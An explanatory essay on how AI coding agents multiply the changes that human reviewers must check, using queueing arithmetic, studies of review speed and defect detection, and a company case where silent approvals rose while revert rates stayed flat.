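# Keeping human review effective when AI multiplies the changes to be reviewed

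## What reviewers do and why more changes overload them

Review is the step at which someone checks a proposed change before an organisation adopts it. Software teams review changes to their code, and government agencies review public comments on proposed rules. Both practices developed when proposals took effort to produce, which kept their number low enough for reviewers to read them. AI has removed much of that effort. A person can now produce a code change or a page of comment on a regulation in a few minutes, and so can a software agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task with little supervision. Someone still has to decide what to do with each result.

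### One pull request and one public comment

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong tax on gift cards, and a developer sets out to fix it. She follows the process that *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes as typical. She writes the fix on a separate branch, a private copy of the code, and saves her work in bundles called commits. Then she opens a pull request to submit the change to her colleagues for review. Automated tests run, and a reviewer reads the lines that the change adds and removes. He asks why refunds use a different rounding rule, and she replies with an explanation and a two-line correction. He approves the pull request and she merges it, adding the change to the shared code. Customers get the fix in the next release, a packaged version of the software. If the fix breaks refunds, the team can revert it with a later change that undoes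 it.

A public comment takes longer to handle. Under notice and comment, the US procedure for making regulations, an agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider the public's comments before finalising it. Suppose the agency proposes a lower limit for a contaminant in drinking water and gives utilities two years to comply. The manager of a small utility comments that the only firms able to install the filters in her state have a three-year waiting list. Her comment goes into the docket, the public file on the rule. After the comment period closes, agency staff or contractors read it, tag it by subject and group it with other comments about the deadline. An engineer looks into the waiting list, and officials decide whether to move the date. Months later, the agency responds in the preamble to the final rule rather than writing back to her. There it describes the objection and explains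 what it changed, or why it changed nothing.

The main difference is that a code reviewer must decide on every change, while an agency has a legal duty to answer the significant points raised, however many people raise them. If ten people each send a nearly identical fix for the gift-card bug, the team has ten pull requests to accept or close. Ten thousand letters about filter installers may need only one paragraph of reply, but the agency's staff still have to find the points in them, and a single letter with a new fact can matter more than all the others together. Extra volume therefore means more decisions for a software team, but mostly more searching for an agency. Pull requests also arrive all the time, while comments pile up until a closing date, and the agency has to get through them all before it can issue the rule.

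### What review is for

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird in which finding defects was the main motivation for code review, though developers also benefited in other ways.

Review also checks whether a change does what the team intended. A change can run without errors and still be wrong because it solves a problem the team does not have or removes a deliberate safeguard. Tests are weak protection against this because the author of the change often writes them too, with the same misunderstanding. A reviewer who knows what the team wanted can check the change against that, and the pull request discussion records why the team accepted it.

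Review also helped the developers in Bacchelli and Bird's study share knowledge. Someone who reviews the gift-card fix learns how the tax code works and can repair it when its author is on holiday. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer among the purposes of review identified in research from before coding agents, along with training newcomers, keeping a team aware of its own code, and governance, which includes assigning responsibility. An approval adds the reviewer's name to the change, so after an incident the team knows who proposed it and who approved it.

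The comment process has counterparts to all of these. Comments expose factual errors in a proposed rule and effects its drafters did not intend. From comments, officials also learn things that only the people subject to the rule know, such as the length of an installer's waiting list. The agency's published reply then commits it to reasons that a court can examine.

The purposes are worth separating because a remedy for overload can serve one but not another. An automatic check may catch the rounding error without any human learning how the tax code works. Treude and Baltes identify five roles of the pull request: integrating changes, reviewing them, recording the rationale, establishing accountability, and letting outsiders contribute. In 50 documents by companies, maintainers (the people who run open-source projects) and other practitioners, they found no proposed replacement for pull requests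 that had been documented as filling all five roles.

### Why writing outran checking

Some invented but reasonable figures show the scale of the problem. Suppose a developer spends two working days on a change and a colleague needs 45 minutes to review it. One full-time reviewer can then keep up with about twenty such developers. If the developer instead spends ten minutes instructing an agent to make each change, and does that all day, she creates enough work for four or five full-time reviewers.

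AI has reduced the effort of writing a change more than the effort of reviewing it, because a reviewer still has to understand the change, including its effect on code that the change does not touch. People who wrote a change by hand also did part of the reviewer's job by reading it, but someone who delegates a change to AI may not have read it, and then the reviewer is the first person to do so. Ghostty, an open-source terminal program, now closes pull requests from people whom no maintainer has vouched for. Treude and Baltes report that the project attributed this policy to the loss of the "natural effort-based backpressure" that used to hold back careless contributions.

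The number of pull requests that agents open on GitHub, the largest host of shared code, has grown quickly. Treude and Baltes, citing a news article from that month, report more than 17 million a month in June 2026. The notes to an interview with GitHub's chief operating officer on the podcast AI & I date that figure to March, which fits GitHub's later count better. In September agents opened 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), an account of GitHub's annual statistics. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same six months. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) notes that GitHub treats this share as a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects.

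But these totals overstate the load on reviewers. Many repositories (the folders in which projects keep their code) belong to one person, who opens a pull request, glances at it and merges it without a colleague ever seeing it. A chart that Willison (2026) photographed at GitHub's conference shows that people were merging 220 million pull requests a month by October, a rate that had tripled in less than a year. That growth would be hard to explain if a second person thoroughly reviewed every change before it was merged. Either many changes get no such review or the reviews have become quicker, and GitHub's totals don't show which.

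Demirer and colleagues come closer to measuring the bottleneck. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, before the tools had spread so widely. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who had adopted all three made 2.8 times as many commits as they otherwise would have. The effect shrank at each later stage:

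| What the researchers counted | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories touched | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Reviewers get 2.5 times as many pull requests. Lines of code grew about seven times as much as pull requests did, so the average pull request has probably become much longer too.

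Demirer and colleagues put the shrinkage down to human bottlenecks, among them the review of pull requests. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one input can stand in for another, and a value below 1 means that the two work as complements: more of one is of little use without more of the other. For illustration, give AI output *A* and human effort *H* equal weight and set both to 1 at the start. With an elasticity of 0.25, finished output is

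Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Under those assumptions, doubling *A* while *H* stays fixed raises the team's output by 21%, and an agent that wrote infinitely fast would raise it by only 26%. Any further gain would have to come from the human side.

The study does not isolate review, and some of the gap between pull requests and releases surely has other causes. A team may put more changes into each release without releasing more often. Demand may also be limited. In the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, the number of new apps rose, but their total use in their first three months did not. The sample also provides little evidence about software that companies write for internal use. Still, the finding is consistent with what practitioners report. Treude and Baltes found a shortage of reviewing capacity mentioned in 35 of their 50 documents, more than any other problem. However, vendors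 wrote 22 of the 50, and many of them sell products meant to address the problem.

More changes would overload reviewers even if agents wrote code exactly as well as people do, because ten times as many changes would contain ten times as many harmful ones, and the same reviewers would have to find them. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared agents with people by following merged pull requests in popular public repositories for 90 days and looking for later commits that undid them. Teams reverted 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by another agent, Devin. Three other agents' rates did not differ measurably from the human rate. The data end in July 2025, several generations of models ago, and people may have given the agents easier tasks.

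### The arithmetic of a review queue

In a hypothetical organisation, reviewers have a combined 750 hours a month for reviewing, and a thorough review takes 45 minutes. They can therefore check 1,000 changes thoroughly each month, which is their reviewing capacity. Utilisation is the rate at which changes arrive divided by that capacity. When 800 changes arrive each month, utilisation is 0.8 and the reviewers have 150 hours to spare.

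Keeping up does not mean that nobody waits. Changes come in bursts, before a deadline or after a holiday, and a reviewer cannot store the quiet Tuesday afternoon and spend it on Friday. A general result known as Little's law connects the length of the queue with the time that changes spend in it:

L = λW

*L* is the average number of changes waiting or under review, λ (lambda) is the number that arrive per month, and *W* is the average time, in months, that each one spends in the system. The law holds for any queue that stays stable over the long run, whatever order the reviewers work in. If 800 changes arrive each month and each spends a quarter of a month in the system, about 200 are open at any moment. Dividing *L* by λ gives the average time in the system. Treude and Baltes report that the project behind the Rust programming language had 1,281 open pull requests. In a project with that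 many open and 1,000 arriving and leaving every month, a pull request would stay open for about 1.3 months on average.

One more step shows how the time depends on utilisation. Imagine a single reviewer who takes changes in order of arrival. The changes arrive at random, and review times vary widely around an average *S*, in the pattern that queueing theorists call exponential. A new change finds *L* others ahead of it on average. Each of those needs *S*, and then the new change needs its own *S*:

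W = LS + S

Little's law lets us write λW for *L*. Since λS is the utilisation, usually written ρ (rho), this becomes W = ρW + S, and so

W = S / (1 − ρ)

The average change spends twice the review time in the system at a utilisation of 0.5, 5 times the review time at 0.8, and 20 times at 0.95. With reviews of 45 minutes, that is 3 hours and 45 minutes at 0.8 and 15 hours at 0.95. These are hours of reviewing, and few people review all day. Someone who reviews for two and a half hours a day needs six working days to get through 15 hours. In the invented organisation, 150 more changes a month, a rise of 19%, would raise utilisation from 0.8 to 0.95 and make the average time in the system four times as long.

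If several reviewers share one list, any of them can pick up the next change, so waits are much shorter at the same utilisation. The single-reviewer formula fits better where only one person understands the code being changed, which is fairly common. In both cases, waits rise steeply as utilisation approaches 1, so a small increase in work may cause long delays for a team that looks comfortably busy.

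Above 1, the formula stops applying, because the queue never settles. Each month adds the difference between arrivals and capacity to the backlog. The organisation can let that happen, or it can leave some changes unreviewed, or it can spend less time on each:

| Changes arriving per month | Utilisation | Monthly growth of the backlog, if every change waits for a thorough review | Share reviewed, if the rest go through unchecked | Minutes available per change, if reviewers look at all of them |
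|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.8 | none | 100% | 56 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 50% | 22.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,000 | 10% | 4.5 |

With 2,000 arrivals a month, the backlog reaches 12,000 changes after a year. A change added then waits another year for review, by which time the surrounding code has changed and the fix may no longer fit. With 10,000 arrivals a month, the organisation would need 7,500 hours of reviewing a month to review every change thoroughly, ten times what it has.

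Suppose 20 of those 10,000 changes would each cause an incident, such as an outage or a leak of customer data. If the reviewers check 1,000 changes thoroughly and choose them without regard to risk, they will review two of the 20 on average, and the other 18 will be merged without review. If they instead spend 4.5 minutes on every change, they will review all 20, and how many they catch will depend on the detection rate, the probability that a review finds a harmful defect when there is one.

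### Waiting time, coverage and depth

So when a review process is overloaded, changes can wait longer, a smaller share of them can get any review (coverage), or each review can be less careful (depth). Organisations usually see some of all three, often without anyone having decided how much of each to accept.

Waiting time is the easiest of these to measure. Treude and Baltes cite figures from Faros AI, a company that sells analytics on developers' work and has data on 22,000 developers. Faros compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. Median time in review was 441.5% higher in the high-use period, or more than five times as long. In the single-reviewer model, average time in review increases by that much when utilisation rises from 0.5 to about 0.91, so the work need not have grown fivefold. Longer changes or more rounds of correction could also produce such an increase.

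The evidence conflicts on whether more changes are being merged without review. In the Faros data, pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. But Agarwal and colleagues found that in public repositories, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human pull requests. Teams may have first let agents' changes through out of curiosity and later brought them under their normal rules. The two sources also cover different populations, and both describe a period before the surge of summer 2026. In addition, a count like Faros's can record a change as unreviewed when a team discussed it inside the conversation with the agent that wrote it, because, as Treude and Baltes point out, such a review leaves no comment on the pull request.

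The depth of a review is even harder to observe. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests are merged several times faster than human ones and attract less discussion per line. Hurried reading could explain this, but so could simple, well-specified tasks. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the changes was the developer who had set the agent to work, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. The researchers warn that this comparison reverses depending on whether that developer is counted as a reviewer or as the author.

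In the invented organisation with its 10,000 changes, reviewers are likely to cope by reviewing each change less thoroughly. Authors complain about delays, and many teams require an approval for every change, so reviewers are under pressure not to postpone or skip reviews. A reviewer can satisfy both the authors and the rule by approving each change after four and a half minutes, and GitHub will record that approval the same way as one that took 45 minutes.

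## How review quality falls as changes get larger and faster

A 4.5-minute review is worth doing only if it finds some of the defects that a 45-minute review would. Long before AI wrote code, researchers were measuring how the size of a change and the pace of review affect review quality. Teams still quote those older numbers, though the best-known one is among the hardest to interpret.

### Lines per review and lines per hour

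For ten months up to May 2006, 50 developers at Cisco Systems reviewed every change to the company's conferencing software before it entered the shared code. A tool from Smart Bear Software recorded how many lines they reviewed, how long they took and which defects they logged. Smart Bear analysed 2,500 of these reviews, covering 3.2 million lines. Its summary, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, is the source of the common advice to review 200 to 400 lines at a time.

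The advice comes from a chart of defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines. Density fell sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines, and Smart Bear took this to mean that reviewers were less effective. Density also fell as reviewers went faster. Smart Bear recommended a maximum of 400 to 500 lines an hour and concluded that above 1,000, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all.

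But the density of defects found can fall even when reviewers are just as careful. Suppose a reviewer finds all five defects in a 100-line change to the refund logic, a density of 50 per thousand lines. She then reviews a 1,000-line change in which 900 lines only rename a variable and the other 100 contain five defects. She finds all five again, but the density is now 5. Faster reviews can also find fewer defects without being careless, because simple code is quicker to read and has fewer defects, and because writing up a defect takes time. Telling a careless review from a clean change requires knowing how many defects there were to find, which defect density doesn't measure.

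Smart Bear attributed low defect density to lapses of attention in large reviews but to clean code in annotated ones. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change for the reviewer beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those. The notes might have made reviewers less careful, or the authors might have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and settled on the second explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code. Both interpretations of low density may be right, but the article describes no such check for the large reviews.

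The definition of a defect was also loose. It included any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, as Conley explains in a blog post about the book that gives the full account of the study. The analysts did not fully trust the defects logged in the tool, so they counted defects from the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. Smart Bear also had a commercial interest in the results, and its article refers readers to the book for the statistical methods.

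Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs from the Personal Software Process. Because developers using this method review their own work and record their defects, the researchers could estimate the share of defects that a review removed, which is a better measure than the number per line. The pace of review made a difference even after they accounted for developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or slower, reviews caught more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs. However, checking one's own program differs from checking a colleague's change to a large system, and the study did not assign review pace at random.

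At 200 lines an hour, a 45-minute review covers 150 lines. If that is the average change in the invented organisation, a reviewer with four and a half minutes per change has to read 2,000 lines an hour, twice the speed at which Smart Bear no longer believed that reviewers were reading the code. If changes became seven times as long, in line with the figures from Demirer and colleagues, each would be 1,050 lines and take more than five hours to review at 200 lines an hour. The organisation's 750 hours would then be enough for 143 changes a month instead of 1,000.

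### Many files in one change

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that developers at Microsoft considered a smaller share of the comments on their changes useful as reviews covered more files, though the drop became noticeable only at 20 files or more. The share also rose with the reviewer's familiarity with the code, from 33% when the reviewer was new to that part of the code to about 67% by the third review of it.

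Later work supports the first finding better than the second. Turzo and Bosu also found that comments were less useful on changes with more lines, but they found no significant effect of the reviewer having written or reviewed the same files before. The share of useful comments is also a poor measure of how many defects a reviewer misses, because someone who skims a change and leaves one useful comment scores 100%.

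In a change with many files, some come last, usually because their names are late in the alphabet. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a file's position affects what reviewers find. They wrote a change of five short files and planted a bug in each of two. One bug denied some customers a discount they should have received. The other, a missing "break" statement, made the program charge British customers the wrong amount for shipping. The researchers randomly assigned 106 participants, most of them software developers, to see one bug in the first file and the other in the last, or the reverse.

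| Bug | Participants who found it in the first file | Participants who found it in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011), but the one in the second easily could be (p = 0.346). For the discount bug, Fregnan and colleagues report 64% lower odds of detection in the last file than in the first. Odds are the number of people who found the bug divided by the number who didn't, so the detection rate fell by less, from 61% to 36%. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Nearly three-quarters of participants thought the position of the discount bug had not influenced them.

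The change was only about 250 lines long, well under Smart Bear's upper limit, yet roughly half of the participants missed each bug. They had less at stake than in their jobs, since nobody was going to run the code. But of the 372 people who opened the experiment, those who finished it may have been more patient than the average reviewer.

In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for the same effect in 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as buggy if the next pull request to change it was a bug fix, which they identified by words such as "fix" or "error" in its commit messages. By this rule 57% of the files were buggy, a figure that probably reflects the rule more than the code. The share rose from 56.7% for files in first place to 61.5% for files in thirtieth place, and the correlation between position and bugs was only 0.02.

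Rahman and colleagues' results on size are stranger. More than 60% of files were buggy in changes of two or three files, 35.1% in changes of ten, and over 59% in changes of more than twenty. They suggest that reviewers of very small changes lack context. Such a deep dip at ten files could also be a quirk of the data, and the researchers warn teams against aiming for ten files.

Each additional file in a pull request reduced a given file's odds of receiving a comment by 8.7%. This compounds, so a file in a 20-file change has about a fifth of the odds of a file in a two-file change. Reviewers may be spreading their attention thinly, or large changes may contain many files that need no comment. Files that later turned out to be buggy had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, so a comment did not indicate that a file was safe. Difficult code may attract both comments and bugs.

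### Unreviewed changes and silent approvals

Reviewers who run out of time may also skip a change or approve it without comment. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) examined whether components with less review had more defects in three open-source projects: the application framework Qt and the graphics and image-analysis toolkits VTK and ITK. The researchers counted the defects fixed in each component, meaning a directory of code, in the six months after a release. They took into account other likely causes of defects, such as the component's size, its earlier defects and its number of occasional contributors.

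The researchers found a statistically significant link between review coverage and defects in two of the four releases. The Qt results depended heavily on the method. In version 5.1, 11% of the fully reviewed components had defects after release, compared with 35% of the others, but coverage explained nothing further once the researchers accounted for size and occasional contributors. In version 5.0, the raw gap was small, 18% against 23%, and only the fuller analysis found a significant link.

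Among fully reviewed components, McIntosh and colleagues found that those with more silent approvals had more defects in all three releases that had enough data. More defects were also linked to authors approving their own changes in one release, and to reviews faster than 200 lines an hour in another. The researchers estimated that a Qt 5.0 component would have five additional defects if authors alone had approved 84% or more of its changes. However, they rounded every positive prediction up to a whole number, so a reported five can be anything above four, and a reported one can be a tenth of a defect.

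Confounding is a more serious problem. Maintainers may approve changes to a neglected part of the code without discussion, and that part may have many defects because of the neglect rather than the lack of discussion. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis on the original Qt data and on data from Google's Chrome browser. Whether a review measure seemed to matter depended on the release and the other measures in the model. Models without any review measures fitted the data as well or better.

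Krutauz and colleagues then used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which measures depend directly on which others. They found no direct link between review and later defects in either project. Files with many earlier defects tended to have both more undiscussed changes and more later defects. McIntosh, whom they consulted, agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

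This does not make review useless. Reviewers had checked 98% of the changes in Qt 5.0, and Chrome's developers must have every change reviewed, so there was little unreviewed code for comparison. Neither project resembles an organisation that can review only one change in ten.

### The argument that review finds few bugs anyway

Hurrying code review should do little harm if reviews rarely catch bugs. Czerwonka and colleagues argue from experience at Microsoft that reviews often find no functional defect serious enough to block a change. Only about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half were about maintainability, or how easy the code will be to understand and change later.

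Other researchers found a similar mix. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from industrial and student reviews and found that 75% did not affect the software's visible behavior. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli examined hundreds of review comments at Microsoft and found that reviews were less about defects than expected.

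Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that none of this gives a detection rate, meaning the share of the code's defects that reviewers find. Suppose reviewers write 1,000 comments and 150 of them (15%) identify real defects. If the code contained 200 defects, the reviewers found three-quarters of them, but if it contained 1,500, they found only a tenth.

Czerwonka and colleagues have a stronger argument about the time review takes. They cite figures showing that developers spend an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes and wait a median of about 24 hours for the necessary approvals. They ask whether every change needs the same treatment. Their figures also suggest that overload could do damage that incident counts would not show for a while. A rushed team might stop commenting on confusing names and duplicated logic long before outages increased, and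 notice the effect only when the code had become hard to change.

### Patent examiners with less time

The code studies above compare reviews that differed in many ways at once, or vary the order of files rather than the time available. Promotions at the US Patent Office come closer to an experiment on the effect of review time. Examiners there spend an average of 19 hours on an application, and each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts their allotted hours by roughly 10 to 15%.

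In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions, using more than a million applications the patent office handled between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners should not have received easier ones. Some promotions and pay rises do not change the time allowed per application, which helps separate the effect of time from the effect of seniority.

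From the lowest to the highest grade in the comparison, patent examiners' time per application fell by about half, and the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. With less time, they searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications as obvious, a judgement that takes a lot of time because it requires piecing together several earlier sources.

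The additional grants were not necessarily mistakes, since examiners might have been too strict before. Frakes and Wasserman checked how the same inventions fared at the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application. After examiners received promotions that cut their time per application, the inventions they approved were less likely to also win patents in Europe and Japan. This suggests that at least some of the additional grants were mistakes.

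The errors went in that direction because the law requires an examiner to grant a patent unless they can state a reason for refusing it. Code review is similar in practice, because approving a change takes one click, while objecting requires an argument. Hurried code reviewers are therefore likely to err towards approval too. How far they would err is less clear, because half of 19 hours is still more than a working day, whereas the reviewers in the invented organisation would lose 90% of their 45 minutes.

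### Rare defects

Only 20 of the 10,000 changes in the invented organisation, or 0.2%, would cause an incident, and people are bad at finding rare things. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe studied this with X-ray images of luggage. In his example, reported by the Boston radio station WBUR (2011), a typical searcher looks through 40 bags, 20 of which contain weapons, and misses about four of the 20. If the same 20 bags are among 1,000, the searcher misses eight or nine.

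Cox (2026) outlines the usual explanation in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. When targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one, give up sooner when they see nothing, and raise fewer false alarms. A code reviewer who reacted this way would work quickly and make few unnecessary objections, which might look like an improvement.

When targets are even rarer, detection can drop sharply. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of searches in a game whose players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Thirty of the 78 kinds were that rare. Like code reviewers, the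 players were looking for common and rare problems at once, and they seem to have adjusted their attention to how often each appeared.

The effect may extend to trained professionals. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* reports that breast screening misses 20 to 30% of cancers, and suggests that rarity could account for about half of these misses. Code review may differ because a reviewer has to work out what a program will do, not just recognise a shape in a picture. Also, some misses in fast visual searches are probably hasty answers that people would correct if they could.

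If AI multiplies harmful and harmless changes equally, the harmful share stays at 0.2% however many changes there are. Harmful changes make up a smaller share of what human reviewers see if tests or other automatic checks remove the obvious problems first.

### The shape of the decline

Kemerer and Paulk's developers found a little over half of their defects when reviewing at a careful pace, and Fregnan and colleagues' participants found about half of the defects in a short change. So even unhurried review probably misses a lot. Faster reading appears to lower the share found, and some defects also appear to be missed more often when their file is at the end of the list. Nobody has established that detection drops sharply at 200 lines or at 20 files. People noticed drops at those points in two different measures, neither of which was a detection rate.

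How steeply detection falls matters to the invented organisation. Suppose a 45-minute review finds a harmful defect half of the time. Thorough reviews of 1,000 randomly chosen changes will cover two of the 20 harmful ones on average and catch one. Whether 4.5-minute reviews of all 10,000 would do better depends on how the chance of detection builds up during a review. If a reviewer who has not yet found the defect is equally likely to find it in each further minute, the probability of finding it within *t* minutes is

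D(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/45)

This comes to 50% after 45 minutes and 6.7% after 4.5 minutes. With 20 harmful changes, the short reviews would catch 1.3 on average, slightly more than the thorough ones. But if a reviewer needs ten minutes to work out what a change is for, the short reviews catch nothing. The first pattern seems plausible for a mistyped number, and the second for a refund rule that conflicts with code elsewhere. The studies do not show which is more common among the defects that cause incidents.

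These studies provide even less evidence about AI-written changes. Most are older than coding agents. Rahman and colleagues published theirs in September 2026, but their models of reviewers' comments do not distinguish agents' code from people's. The old detection rates may not apply to agents' code. For example, reviewers may treat untidy code as a reason to look more closely, and code from an agent can be tidy and wrong. The Cisco result on annotated changes is also doubtful here. Those changes probably had fewer defects because their authors went back over their own work to write the notes. An agent can attach a fluent explanation to a change that no person has read, and a reviewer may then only check that the code matches the explanation.

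## Measuring whether review still finds problems

Software teams usually track how many pull requests they merge, how long those take and how many they later revert. These numbers can all look good while human review gets thinner. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this at a company that shared its private repositories and its records of AI use.

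### A company that doubled its output

The company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Developers could use commercial coding tools with no spending limit. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

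Early adopters of AI were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect. The researchers instead measured how each developer's monthly output changed after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. This method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption without proving it.

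Developers opened about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate, which is conservative, is that AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The raw increase was larger, from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

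The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A substantive review (a human wrote at least one comment) | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent approval by a human | about 50% | about 50% |

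Reviewers were doing at least as much work as before. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were 310 at the end. Reviewers commented on about 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

The usual metrics gave little cause for concern. Developers merged 91% of their pull requests before and 85% after, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Delays also appeared to improve, because more changes were bypassing the review queue. At the worst point in 2025, one merged pull request in ten took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge, and that figure fell in early 2026. But among pull requests with a substantive review,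 the same measure peaked near 114 hours and then stayed around 73, above its earlier level of about 63.

Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those the company had labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. But by the end, about 90% of pull requests had that label, so the decline in review still affected mostly AI-written code. The review figures also track only one company over time, with no similar company without AI for comparison. The study's careful before-and-after comparison applies to developers' output, not to review.

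### Two explanations for a flat revert rate

Perhaps quality held because the company stopped commenting on changes that never needed a comment, and its AI reviewers caught defects that people no longer looked for. He and colleagues looked for signs of trouble beyond reverts. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-labelled pull request than after merging one without that label. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general, not specifically with repairs.

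The other possibility is that defects got through and the revert rate did not reflect them. Developers fix most bugs by adding a correction rather than undoing the original change. In the 22 projects behind *ReDef* (2025), a dataset of defective code, reverts made up about 13% of the commits related to fixes. Many reverts also have nothing to do with defects. *ReDef* discarded about half of its 6,257 candidate reverts, mostly because developers had not clearly explained why they were undoing the change.

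Reverts can also come late. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) found that the median delay before Linux developers reverted a patch was 20 days for one kind of patch and 250 days for another. In a growing company, such delays make the measured revert rate too low. Suppose a team always reverts 2% of its changes, eight months after merging them. This month it merges 3,100 changes and reverts 30 of the 1,500 it merged eight months ago. Its dashboard divides the 30 reverts by the 3,100 merges and shows a revert rate of about 1%, half the true rate.

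Security flaws can take even longer to surface. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a large 2017 study in which security bugs typically stayed in the code for 438 days, and other bugs for longer. The data from He and colleagues end ten months after the company set its target. At that pace, more than half of the security bugs that entered the code in those months would still have been there when the data ended. Their check for follow-up fixes covered only the first one or two weeks after a merge. *SoK* (2026), a study of bugs in operating system kernels, reports a median of 35 days between a bug's first recorded crash and its patch, and more than a year for 13% of the bugs that developers fixed.

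Some harm never leads to a revert. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) summarises studies that found more redundant code in agents' pull requests and more complexity in projects that used agents. These problems make later changes harder, but developers rarely revert a working change for that reason.

The most important defects may also be too rare to noticeably change the revert rate. Suppose the invented organisation normally reverts 2% of its 10,000 monthly changes, or 200. If its reviewers start missing ten more of the 20 changes that would cause incidents, and the team reverts all ten, the count rises to 210. Chance alone would typically move a monthly count of 200 by about 14, so nobody would notice the increase.

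He and colleagues themselves warn that the company's AI label may select for safer changes, that the growing volume of changes dilutes revert rates, and that both of their quality measures are short-term and miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They also regard the company as close to a best case for AI, because it had generous budgets and many new repositories. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which seems right and leaves the second explanation open. Counting production incidents as well as reverts, as Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) do at Meta, would help detect serious defects, though only after they have done damage.

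### Coverage and depth by risk

A company-wide coverage of 68% doesn't show whether reviewers are looking at the riskiest changes. Suppose a tenth of all changes affect payments, logins or customer data. Reviewers might be looking at all of these and 64% of the rest, which would be a sensible way to save time. Or they might be looking at only 20% of the risky changes and 73% of the others, perhaps because the risky ones are longer and people put them off. Overall coverage is about 68% in both cases. A team should therefore measure coverage and the share of substantive reviews separately for each class of risk. If the fall is confined to harmless changes, the first explanation of the flat revert rate becomes much more likely.

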